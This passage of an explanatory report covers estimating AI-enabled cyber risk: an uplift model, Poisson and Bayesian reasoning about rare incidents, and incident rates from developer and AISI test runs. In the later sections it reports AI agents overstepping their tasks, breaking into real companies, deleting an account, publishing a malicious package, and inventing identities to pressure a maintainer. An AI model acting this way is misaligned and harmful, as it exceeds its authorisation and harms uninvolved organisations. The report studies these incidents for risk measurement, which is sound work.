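The evidence partly supports this objection. Crosignani and colleagues found that substitutes reduced the losses from NotPetya, but losses still spread widely. The insurer Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 policyholders, found that the average cost of a claim fell 19% in a year even as attacks increased. Better protection and faster recovery may explain part of the fall. However, Coalition's customers may be better protected than other companies, and one year's average is a poor guide to the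 risk of a disaster when losses are heavy-tailed.

Substitutes help least when many companies need them at once, because other suppliers may not have enough spare capacity or the same attack may have hit them too. A bank is also hard to replace within hours in the middle of a day's payments. Repair can end an outage, but it can't recover stolen data, and credentials stolen from a victim may still open other networks after the victim's systems are running normally.

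A backup supplier therefore gives much less protection if it depends on the same cloud or login service as the main one. Companies can check for shared services before an attack, and insurers could ask about them before covering supplier failures.

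## Estimating how much AI adds to the risk

Uplift is the increase in expected harm when attackers use AI. Loss records cannot show it directly, because they don't include what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Insurers' models don't isolate it either. One of the first detailed attempts to isolate it came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, first without AI and then with it, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

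### Nine attacks, four factors

The study calculates the risk of each kind of attack as a product:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

This is the usual risk formula with the frequency of attempts split in two, because AI can both bring in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. The study measures all damage in dollars, even when an attack on an electricity network could kill people.

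| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small company or regional bank | Phishing, then a falsified invoice |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Organisation with sensitive data | Data theft with bought credentials, then extortion |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small or medium-sized company | Phishing for credentials to sell |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Bank, retailer or telecom company | Flooding a service with traffic |
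| About ten people with about $1 million | Small or medium-sized company | Ransomware and data theft |
| About ten people with about $1 million | Large company | Ransomware and data theft |
| Leading state-level group | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level group | Major electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage |

The team calculated each attack's probability of success by picking the MITRE ATT&CK tactics the attack requires, estimating the chance of succeeding at each tactic, and multiplying those chances.

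### The world without AI

Even estimating the risk without AI takes a lot of guesswork. For ransomware against smaller companies, Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminals and groups who rent ransomware from its developers. They assume that about 200 of these are ten-person teams, that 40% of the teams attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of the remaining teams get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten teams (range 1 to 40), each making about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

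The baseline chances of success are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher permissions, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the encryption itself. Multiplied together, these give about 11%. Victims then pay about 30% of the time, so roughly 3% of attempts end in a ransom. The full product would be a little lower, because this calculation omits the study's other steps, each estimated to be at least 85% likely to succeed.

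An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*) secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, so was evidently paying attention, but plausible errors would be harder to spot than these planted ones.

### From test scores to attacks

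The team used two tests of AI models to estimate how AI would change the baseline. Cybench has 40 security exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay researchers for reporting them. The team ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty and tied every factor to one of the two tests. They then asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest an AI model could solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate each factor if attackers had that model.

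Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team had to convert each model's results into a difficulty cutoff. The best BountyBench result they had was from an OpenAI model that found five of the 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the study treats the model as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. This rule is convenient, but it assumes that finding one very hard flaw is worth as much to an attacker as finding several easy ones, and nothing suggests that this is true.

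Some factors have little to do with either test. Experts disagreed widely, for example, about whether a model that is good at finding flaws would also help criminals persuade victims to pay. A similar problem would arise in an attack through a supplier if the attacker had to deceive the supplier's staff.

### Human and simulated experts

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasoning and made all the estimates again.

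For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage each 55% below the human figures, their total would be 11 times lower. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

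Nobody can yet say which group was closer to the truth, because no data link test scores to the success of real attacks. Both groups made mistakes. One human expert gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, although they had been told it could do everything the weaker one could.

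The human experts' uncertainty ranges were also uneven. An expert who disagrees with everyone else has reason to be less sure, so the team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average. The correlation for individual experts ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have been overconfident or underconfident throughout.

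### Simulating the losses

A Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' estimates into a distribution of losses. In each of many runs, the software picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Because all the values in a run come from one expert, an expert who expects both more attackers and more damage contributes high totals.

Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler but would usually give too low an average, because the ranges stretch further upwards than downwards. The study turns a range into an average with a standard formula for quantities:

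average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Ten teams making 200 attempts each would make 2,000 attempts a year. But if the ends of the baseline ranges were the lowest and highest possible values, the averages would be 13.5 teams and 229 attempts per team, or about 3,100 attempts a year.

The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so it cannot give the chance of a disastrous year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, very large losses need separate modelling.

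### The results

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest increase. The estimates were significantly higher again with AI that could solve the hardest tasks used from both tests. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

All four factors contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied by scenario. Expected losses are the product of the four factors, so the study measures each factor's share by the logarithm of its increase, which makes the shares add up. In an invented example, AI doubles the number of attackers and raises attempts by 20%, the probability of success by 50% and damage by 10%. Expected losses then rise almost fourfold, and the number of attackers accounts for half of the increase.

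The team deliberately chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so increases in seven of the nine are limited evidence of a broad effect. The decreases in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, are more surprising. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average on its own. For example, if a simulated expert replaced a baseline of 10 teams (range 1 to 40) with 11 teams (range 8 to 14), the best guess would rise by 10%, but the average would fall from 13.5 to 11.

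The uncertainty is large, and it grew with AI capability in almost every scenario. In the human experts' results, a minority of very high values pulled the average increase above the entire middle half of the distribution. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help to set priorities. Using them this way still requires care, because a narrower range can turn an increase into a decrease.

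Attacks since then have cast doubt on the finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the added risk. The simulated experts gave this factor less weight partly because they thought that more attempts would increase the risk of getting caught and that people would have to check the AI's work. In under two days, the PaperCut attacker's agents got into nearly twice as many organisations as a ten-person ransomware team would attack in a year under the baseline estimate. PaperCut may be an extreme case, and the agents rarely gained full control, but the attack suggests that the estimates for attempts were too low.

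### Applying the method to several organisations

The method suits a chain in one respect, because it uses each step's probability given that the attacker has completed the previous one. Tying the factors to test scores also accounts for one cause the steps share, since a better AI model can improve every step at once.

But the study's Bayesian network works in only one direction. It can calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not how a discovery at one step should change the estimate for another. If the invented insurer learned of a break-in at its software supplier, it could not use the model to update the chance of a break-in at the IT provider.

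The model also gives each tactic a single probability, however often the attacker uses it. For an attack that passes through three companies, an expert would have to combine the chances of three different break-ins into one number. Each step either succeeds or fails, so the model omits cases where an intruder gets into a supplier but leaves traces that help the next company defend itself.

The most serious gap is that every attack in the study has only one target. Suppliers appear only in the background. The espionage scenario cites Cloud Hopper, a campaign that reached many companies through the firms that managed their computers, but the model covers theft from a single manufacturer.

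The scenario about selling credentials comes closest to a chain, because most of the harm happens when another criminal uses the credentials the first one stole. Murray and colleagues estimate that second attack only roughly, and suggest connecting the model to their ransomware model in future. The combined model would cover two attackers but still only one victim.

Suppose that the insurer's software supplier has 200 similar customers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising the supplier, and that the attacker then gets into half of the customers. Each attempt on the supplier leads to an average of ten victims. A model that covers only the insurer would include a 5% chance of one victim, an average of 0.05 per attempt, and so would understate the expected harm 200-fold.

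The formula therefore needs a fifth factor, the number of victims per successful attack. AI could raise this factor too by letting attackers explore far more of a supplier's customers than the SolarWinds spies did.

The simulation would also have to determine once per attempt whether the supplier was compromised, then apply that result to all its customers. If it drew a separate result for each customer, attempts would still average ten victims, but almost none would harm about 100 customers, when one in ten should.

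To model a serial chain, analysts would have to feed what the attacker gained at one company, such as credentials for particular partners, into the model of the next. They would then need to know which companies have access to which others. Touzet and colleagues also list copulas among the available tools. A copula combines separate probability distributions and specifies how closely the variables move together, which could help with modelling losses at companies that share a supplier. Analysts would still have to estimate the strength of that connection from few past cases.

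The study also assumes that attackers get full use of the AI model and that their targets do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, but leaving out additional victims lowers them, so it is hard to say whether the totals are too high or too low.

### Setting a limit

Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards once a model's cyber capability reaches a set threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these thresholds and found that most rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and treat risk as yes-or-no. A few include numbers. Magic, an AI company, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubling attackers' productivity but later dropped it.

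Their alternative, published in January 2026, breaks each threshold into measurable variables and connects them in a Bayesian network. Their example estimates how likely an employee is to open a malicious email, based on factors such as the AI's command of language and the company's email filter. Unlike the SaferAI study, this approach includes defences and would let analysts work backwards from an incident.

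However, the phishing network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. The SaferAI study has a method for this step, though it relies on expert opinion, so the two approaches could be combined. The phishing example is also further from a chained attack, since it ends when one person opens an email. Jackson and colleagues mention that engineers use Bayesian networks to model how a failure in one part of an industrial plant spreads to others, which might be a better starting point.

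Any threshold for uplift also depends on what the AI is compared with. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in personalised emails that an AI system had researched and written, 4.5 times the 12% who did so for ordinary phishing. But human experts did about as well as the AI, so an attacker who already employed such experts would save time and money by using AI but would not raise their success rate.

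Many companies compare a new model with earlier AI models, which can make a long series of small increases in risk look acceptable. The SaferAI study avoids this by always comparing with a world without AI. That baseline will become harder to observe, because crime statistics from 2026 onwards include many attackers who use AI.

Neither group says how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society. Touzet and colleagues describe one option, in which regulators set a limit in advance, developers model the risk and independent experts audit the results. American aviation rules include a limit of this kind, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A comparable limit for cyberattacks would be hard to enforce while two groups of estimators can differ by a factor of ten on the same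 scenario.

### When the tests reach their ceiling

The best scores available to the SaferAI team in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by the OpenAI model. The BountyBench score was already out of date, because the benchmark's public ranking did not include newer models. Models have improved greatly since, and two have now beaten AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Cybench, at least, probably has little room left to measure further progress.

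Murray and colleagues require tests that the best models are still far from completing, because a test can't be used to distinguish between models that score near its maximum. In the SaferAI study, the hardest Cybench task with an estimate is number 38 of 42. Once a model can solve that task and the hardest one from BountyBench, the estimated uplift stops rising, even if later models are much better.

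The highest estimates are the least certain, because the experts were imagining AI that did not exist yet. These estimates might be too high for a model that has only just reached the ceiling, but they will eventually be too low if attackers' AI keeps improving and defences do not.

Replacing the tests would mean choosing new tasks, ranking them and asking the experts again. The existing process takes weeks or months for one scenario, and a new test may not stay useful for long, as AISI found with its hardest network.

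Time and cost would stay useful as measures for longer than the share of tasks solved. The two models that beat AISI's network both had perfect records, but the newer one was much faster and cheaper. Experts could use such figures to estimate how many attacks a group can afford and how often it would finish one before defenders notice.

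## What one incident says about frequency

Every estimate of yearly losses needs an estimate of how often attacks happen, and for new kinds of attack somebody usually has to guess. Very few known attacks have involved AI agents moving from one organisation to another. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides conclusive evidence on some questions about such attacks, but very little information about their frequency.

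### What a single case can settle

One case is enough to show that something is possible. Since July 2026, it has been clear that agents can break into several organisations without a person directing them. When a case is well documented, investigators can also follow the records step by step to see which route the agents took and which safeguards failed.

Sometimes the records also suggest a cause. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. The training had sometimes rewarded this, according to Axios.

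Findings like these are useful even when no one knows how common such attacks are. A company whose staff let a suspicious test continue should change its rules whether the attacks happen once a decade or once a month.

Calculating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the length of time or the number of runs or organisations in which an incident could have happened. The records of the Hugging Face attack do not include the number of tests at other companies that ended without trouble. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said the two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

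### The Poisson calculation

The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of events in a period is λ, the chance of exactly k events is:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Suppose that analysts have seen one event in one period. They can look for the values of λ that would make this result very unlikely:

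- **If λ is very low**, even one event would be a surprise. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 2.5% when λ is 0.025.
- **If λ is very high**, it would be surprising to see so few. The chance of one or none is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which is 2.5% when λ is 5.6.

With one observed incident, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events per period. If the period is a year, the true rate could be anywhere from once in 40 years to once every nine weeks.

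| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18 | 4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

The first event raises the upper limit only from 3.7 to 5.6. More importantly, it raises the lower limit above zero, which corresponds to learning that the attack is possible.

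### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes what the analyst believed before the event, and updates it. For Poisson events, analysts often choose a prior that works like an imaginary earlier record of a events in b periods. The estimated rate after the update is:

mean = (a + events observed) ÷ (b + periods observed)

Analysts often use the Jeffreys prior when they want the prior to have little influence on the estimate. This prior sets a to 0.5 and b to 0. One event in one period then gives a mean of 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 4.7. A third of that mean still comes from the prior.

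The table compares it with two invented priors. One analyst thinks such attacks are rare and gives that belief the weight of ten years of records containing one attack. The other thinks they are common and gives that belief the weight of two years containing ten attacks. Both then see one attack in one year.

| Prior | Expected attacks per year before | Expected attacks per year after | 95% interval | Chance of another attack next year |
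|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | Not defined | 1.5 | 0.11 to 4.7 | 65% |
| Attacks are rare | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.51 | 16% |
| Attacks are common | 5 | 3.7 | 1.8 to 6.1 | 96% |

The two analysts saw the same attack and calculated correctly, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 20. If they had seen ten attacks in ten years, their estimates would be 0.55 and 1.7 a year, which differ by a factor of three. A frequency estimated from one event is therefore hard to interpret unless its author also publishes the prior.

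### Choosing the period and the class

People often estimate how common a kind of event is because one has just happened, so they are certain to count at least one. Suppose 100 kinds of attack each happen once a century on average. About one of them will happen in a typical year. An analyst who then estimates the rate of that kind of attack from that year alone will get one a year, which is 100 times too high.

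The estimated rate also depends on when the analyst starts the period. For the attack on Hugging Face, counting from 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its tests, gives one event in about a week, or 52 a year. Counting to the end of July gives 1.7 a year if the period starts in January 2026 and 0.6 if it starts in January 2025. Analysts can avoid this problem by defining the event in advance and starting the count after the case that caught their attention, but they may then have to wait years for a usable figure.

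The rate depends just as much on the class of events. At least two experimental programs, including the Morris worm, have escaped and broken into other organisations' computers in 38 years. Attacks in which AI agents targeted several organisations include the PaperCut attacks, the September card theft and the ConnectWise attack, which all happened within seven weeks. A broad class provides more cases and a narrower interval, but the resulting rate averages very different attacks. A hospital worried about break-ins through its suppliers would learn little from either of the two classes above.

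### Rates that change and attacks that others copy

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, but AI models are improving quickly. If attacks became twice as frequent every four months, each year would have eight times as many as the year before. One attack this year would then suggest about eight next year, with an interval of 0.2 to 45. The rate could instead fall if defences improve faster than attackers do, and nobody can tell from a single event which way it is moving.

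Publicity can also lead other attackers to copy a method that worked. Ten independent attacks in a year give an interval of 4.8 to 18. If the ten were five original attacks and one imitation of each, the interval would widen to 3.2 to 23, because only five of the events were independent.

Publicity also prompts companies to search their old records, so disclosures can cluster even when the incidents were spread out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models between 21 July and 6 August 2026. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the earliest Anthropic cases known at the time dated from April.

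### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Estimating how often incidents happen requires the number of cases checked, which a single incident doesn't provide but Anthropic's search did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different victim.

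All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. In each, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open.

In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data. The model eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company, where it also deleted a user's account.

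Another incident involved PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package there, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, which Claude used to enter that company's database. When Claude published the package, it did not know the company existed.

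This incident is the closest of the three to a chain across organisations, although Claude used PyPI through a registered account and did not break into the registry. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that Anthropic had not said whether the security company's system was a decoy built to attract attackers. Anthropic's later description of the system as a live database makes a decoy less likely. If it was a decoy, analysts would have to decide whether to count the access as a break-in.

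In the remaining incident, an internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely. Replays of a single incident can therefore provide some probabilities, but only for what happens once the incident is under way.

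### Counting runs or counting incidents

Six runs out of 141,006 is a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 9.3. Three incidents give 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2.

The two rates differ because four of the six runs attacked the same company for the same reason. If Anthropic had repeated that test more often and 40 runs had attacked the company instead of four, the rate for runs would have risen to about 30 per 100,000, while the rate for incidents would have stayed at about 2.1.

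The interval of 1.6 to 9.3 is also too narrow, because it treats the six runs as independent, although four of them came from one incident. If they were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be about √6, or 2.4. A rough way to allow for the clustering is to square the number of runs in each incident, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a standard deviation of √(4² + 1² + 1²) = √18, or about 4.2, which is 1.7 times as large.

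The right rate depends on what it is for. A tester who wants to know how many runs will need to be stopped should count runs, but someone who wants to know how often a new organisation will be harmed should count incidents, because four runs against one company had only one victim.

The three incidents were not fully independent, because they all depended on the same mistake about internet access. If that mistake counts as a single event, the rate is 0.7 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.02 to 4.0. More runs in the same environments would not have shown whether another testing company had made a similar mistake. Finding that out depends more on the number of environments checked than on the number of runs.

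### A fourth incident and a much larger denominator

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the test eight times during the run, but the command did not work. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

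The total is now seven runs and four incidents, but dividing either number by 141,006 would give the wrong rate. The January run came from a set of records that the July search missed, so the denominator should include those records too.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that few other developers could run a search this large.

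If the July rate of 4.3 per 100,000 had applied to all 481 million transcripts, there would have been about 20,000 runs with unauthorised access instead of seven. This comparison is rough because one run can produce several transcripts. But most of the additional transcripts probably came from work in which Claude had little reason or opportunity to attack anybody. Including them greatly lowers the overall rate but does not reduce the risk in the security tests.

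### Tests at Meta and AISI

Meta's disclosure does not include comparable numbers. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that a mistake by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta did not say how many runs the same mistake affected, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts.

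The incident shows that the problem was not limited to Anthropic's models. But it involved the same testing company, so it is weaker evidence of an industry-wide rate than an incident from an unrelated environment would be.

AISI's *Incident Report* does give the total number of runs, and the resulting rate is far higher. In July 2026, the British institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

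Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%, with an interval of about 4% to 15%. This is about 1,900 times Anthropic's per-run rate, but AISI included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got in. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution.

The ten runs were not independent either. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI recorded were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

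The average also depends heavily on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

| What is counted | Denominator | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July: 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Anthropic, July: 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
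| Anthropic, July: 1 shared mistake | 141,006 runs | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.0 |
| Anthropic, September: 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 0.0015 | 0.0006 to 0.003 |
| AISI: 10 runs, including failed attempts | 122 runs | 8,200 | 4,000 to 15,000 |
| Meta: 1 incident | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

The intervals account only for chance, and they assume the counted events are independent. The choice of denominator changes the rate far more than chance does.

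### How the model and the conditions affect the rate

A rate per run combines how often dangerous conditions arise with how often a model does harm when they do:

harm per run = share of runs with the conditions × chance of harm under those conditions

Anthropic studied the second factor by building a simulation in which a task could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, nearly 20,000 times the rate in the July review. The rate was so much higher largely because Anthropic designed the simulation to produce conditions that were rare in the review.

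In the simulation, the rate varied from one model to the next without a steady trend. It was 22% for Opus 4.7, 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The two newest models were much safer than Mythos 5 but no safer than Opus 4.7. A rate measured on one model could therefore be far from the next model's rate.

Anthropic warns against taking these percentages literally. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models did severe harm only when they had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

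Changing the test conditions may reduce the rate faster than changing the model. In three of the four real incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into its assigned target. Anthropic now asks testing partners to confirm that a task is solvable, state what the agent may attack, and check before every test that the environment is sealed (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If partners do this, the July rate will soon be out of date even for the tests it came from.

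### Why these rates do not apply to criminals

These tests measure how often agents go beyond their tasks. A criminal's agent that breaks into a company is doing what it was told to do, as the PaperCut agents were when they broke into servers. The share of test runs that go wrong therefore can't be used to estimate how often criminals launch such campaigns or how often those campaigns succeed.

The exposure also differs. In Anthropic's tests it is the number of runs, but for crime it would be the number of attempts against a defined group of organisations over a fixed period, including failed and unreported attempts. Criminals choose targets they expect to be profitable or poorly protected, whereas Claude found its victims through a shared name, a public registry and a scan for a missing target.

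Differences in safeguards make the comparison harder still. Anthropic ran its tests without the filters it uses in its public products, and says those filters would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents it reported in July. The rates would therefore not apply to criminals who use those products either.

The rates are also poor estimates for ordinary users' agents, which are given tasks such as sorting invoices rather than breaking into systems. Anthropic considers security tests unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they encourage models to persist and work around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

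In the September card theft, the attacker got into about one company for every four attack projects. That ratio gives a rough idea of how productive one attacker was. For estimating how often such campaigns happen, however, the theft is a single event, so the 95% interval is again 0.025 to 5.6 campaigns per period.

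## Which attacks are noticed, attributed and reported

Anthropic could calculate an incident rate because it had records of all 141,006 test runs. Nobody has comparable records of crime, so estimates of how often criminals use agents to attack several organisations depend on public cases. These include only attacks that somebody noticed, recognised as automated and disclosed.

### From real attacks to public cases

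The number of public cases is a product:

public cases = real attacks × P(noticed) × P(recognised as automated, if noticed) × P(disclosed, if recognised)

In an invented example, victims notice half of all attacks, investigators recognise the automation in 30% of those, and 40% of the recognised attacks become public. Then 6% of all attacks become public (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06), or about one in 17. The table shows how much this share changes with other invented percentages.

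| Change | Noticed | Recognised | Disclosed | Real attacks per public case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 17 |
| Fewer noticed | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 33 |
| More noticed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Fewer recognised | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50 |
| More recognised | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Fewer disclosed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67 |
| More disclosed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8 |
| All three low | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400 |
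| All three high | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |

None of these guesses is absurd, but they give answers ranging from 2 to 400. Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if 17 were right, by the Poisson calculation one public case in a year would be compatible with a true rate of 0.4 to 93 attacks a year.

How likely a victim is to notice an attack depends on what the attacker wants. Extortionists make themselves known to their victims, while spies try to stay hidden. The companies that Anthropic's models entered during tests had not noticed the intrusions. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers current attacks by agents easy to detect because they are noisy, but warns that future tools may be quieter. If they are, fewer cases could become public even as the number of attacks grows.

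Recognising automation is harder than noticing a break-in. ARTEX, the tool that Storm-0940 used in the ConnectWise attack, runs on the attacker's server, so investigators won't find it on a victim's machine (The Hacker News, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, 2026). They have to infer its use from behaviour. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and use of newly discovered credentials as typical signs of an agent, though a skilled person with good scripts could produce some of them.

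Publishing such a list also changes the statistics. If it helps investigators recognise 60% of automated attacks instead of 30%, the number of public cases doubles even if the number of attacks stays the same.

The public record can also misrepresent which attacks are common. Suppose there are 100 automated extortion attacks and 100 automated espionage attacks. Victims notice all the extortion attacks and 30% of the espionage attacks. Investigators recognise the automation in 30% of the noticed attacks of each kind. Victims then disclose half of the recognised extortion cases and a tenth of the recognised espionage cases. The public would hear of 15 extortion attacks and about one espionage attack.

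### One campaign or hundreds of attacks

The PaperCut campaign is one attack if operations are counted, and 395 if the organisations entered are counted. A count can also include failed attempts. In October 2026, the China-based group Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got far enough to plant malware at nine, according to CrowdStrike's findings in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). This could be recorded as one campaign, nine break-ins or more than 200 attempts.

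Police who want to know how many groups to pursue need a count of campaigns. A company that wants to know its own risk needs a rate per organisation:

yearly chance of a break-in ≈ campaigns per year × organisations entered per campaign ÷ organisations exposed

If 20 campaigns a year each enter 100 of a million exposed organisations, a typical organisation has a 0.2% chance of a break-in that year. An analyst who mistook the 2,000 victims' reports for 2,000 separate campaigns, each with 100 victims, would put the chance at 20%.

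The choice of unit matters even more for attacks on suppliers. On 13 November 2026, an attack on KARTE, a Japanese service run by Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). MM Research Institute, a private research company, counted 237 breaches in Japan that month, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. If KARTE was one of the 52, counting each affected company separately would raise the month's total from 237 to more than 2,400.

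A serial chain can disappear from the statistics. In the insurance case, the software supplier might report that somebody altered its product, and the insurer might report a theft of customer records months later. A database would then list two unconnected attacks with one victim each. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, an accurate database entry would have listed one victim and an unknown intruder. The other organisations could be added only after OpenAI came forward five days later.

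### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many animals in a later catch have marks. For attacks, two lists take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

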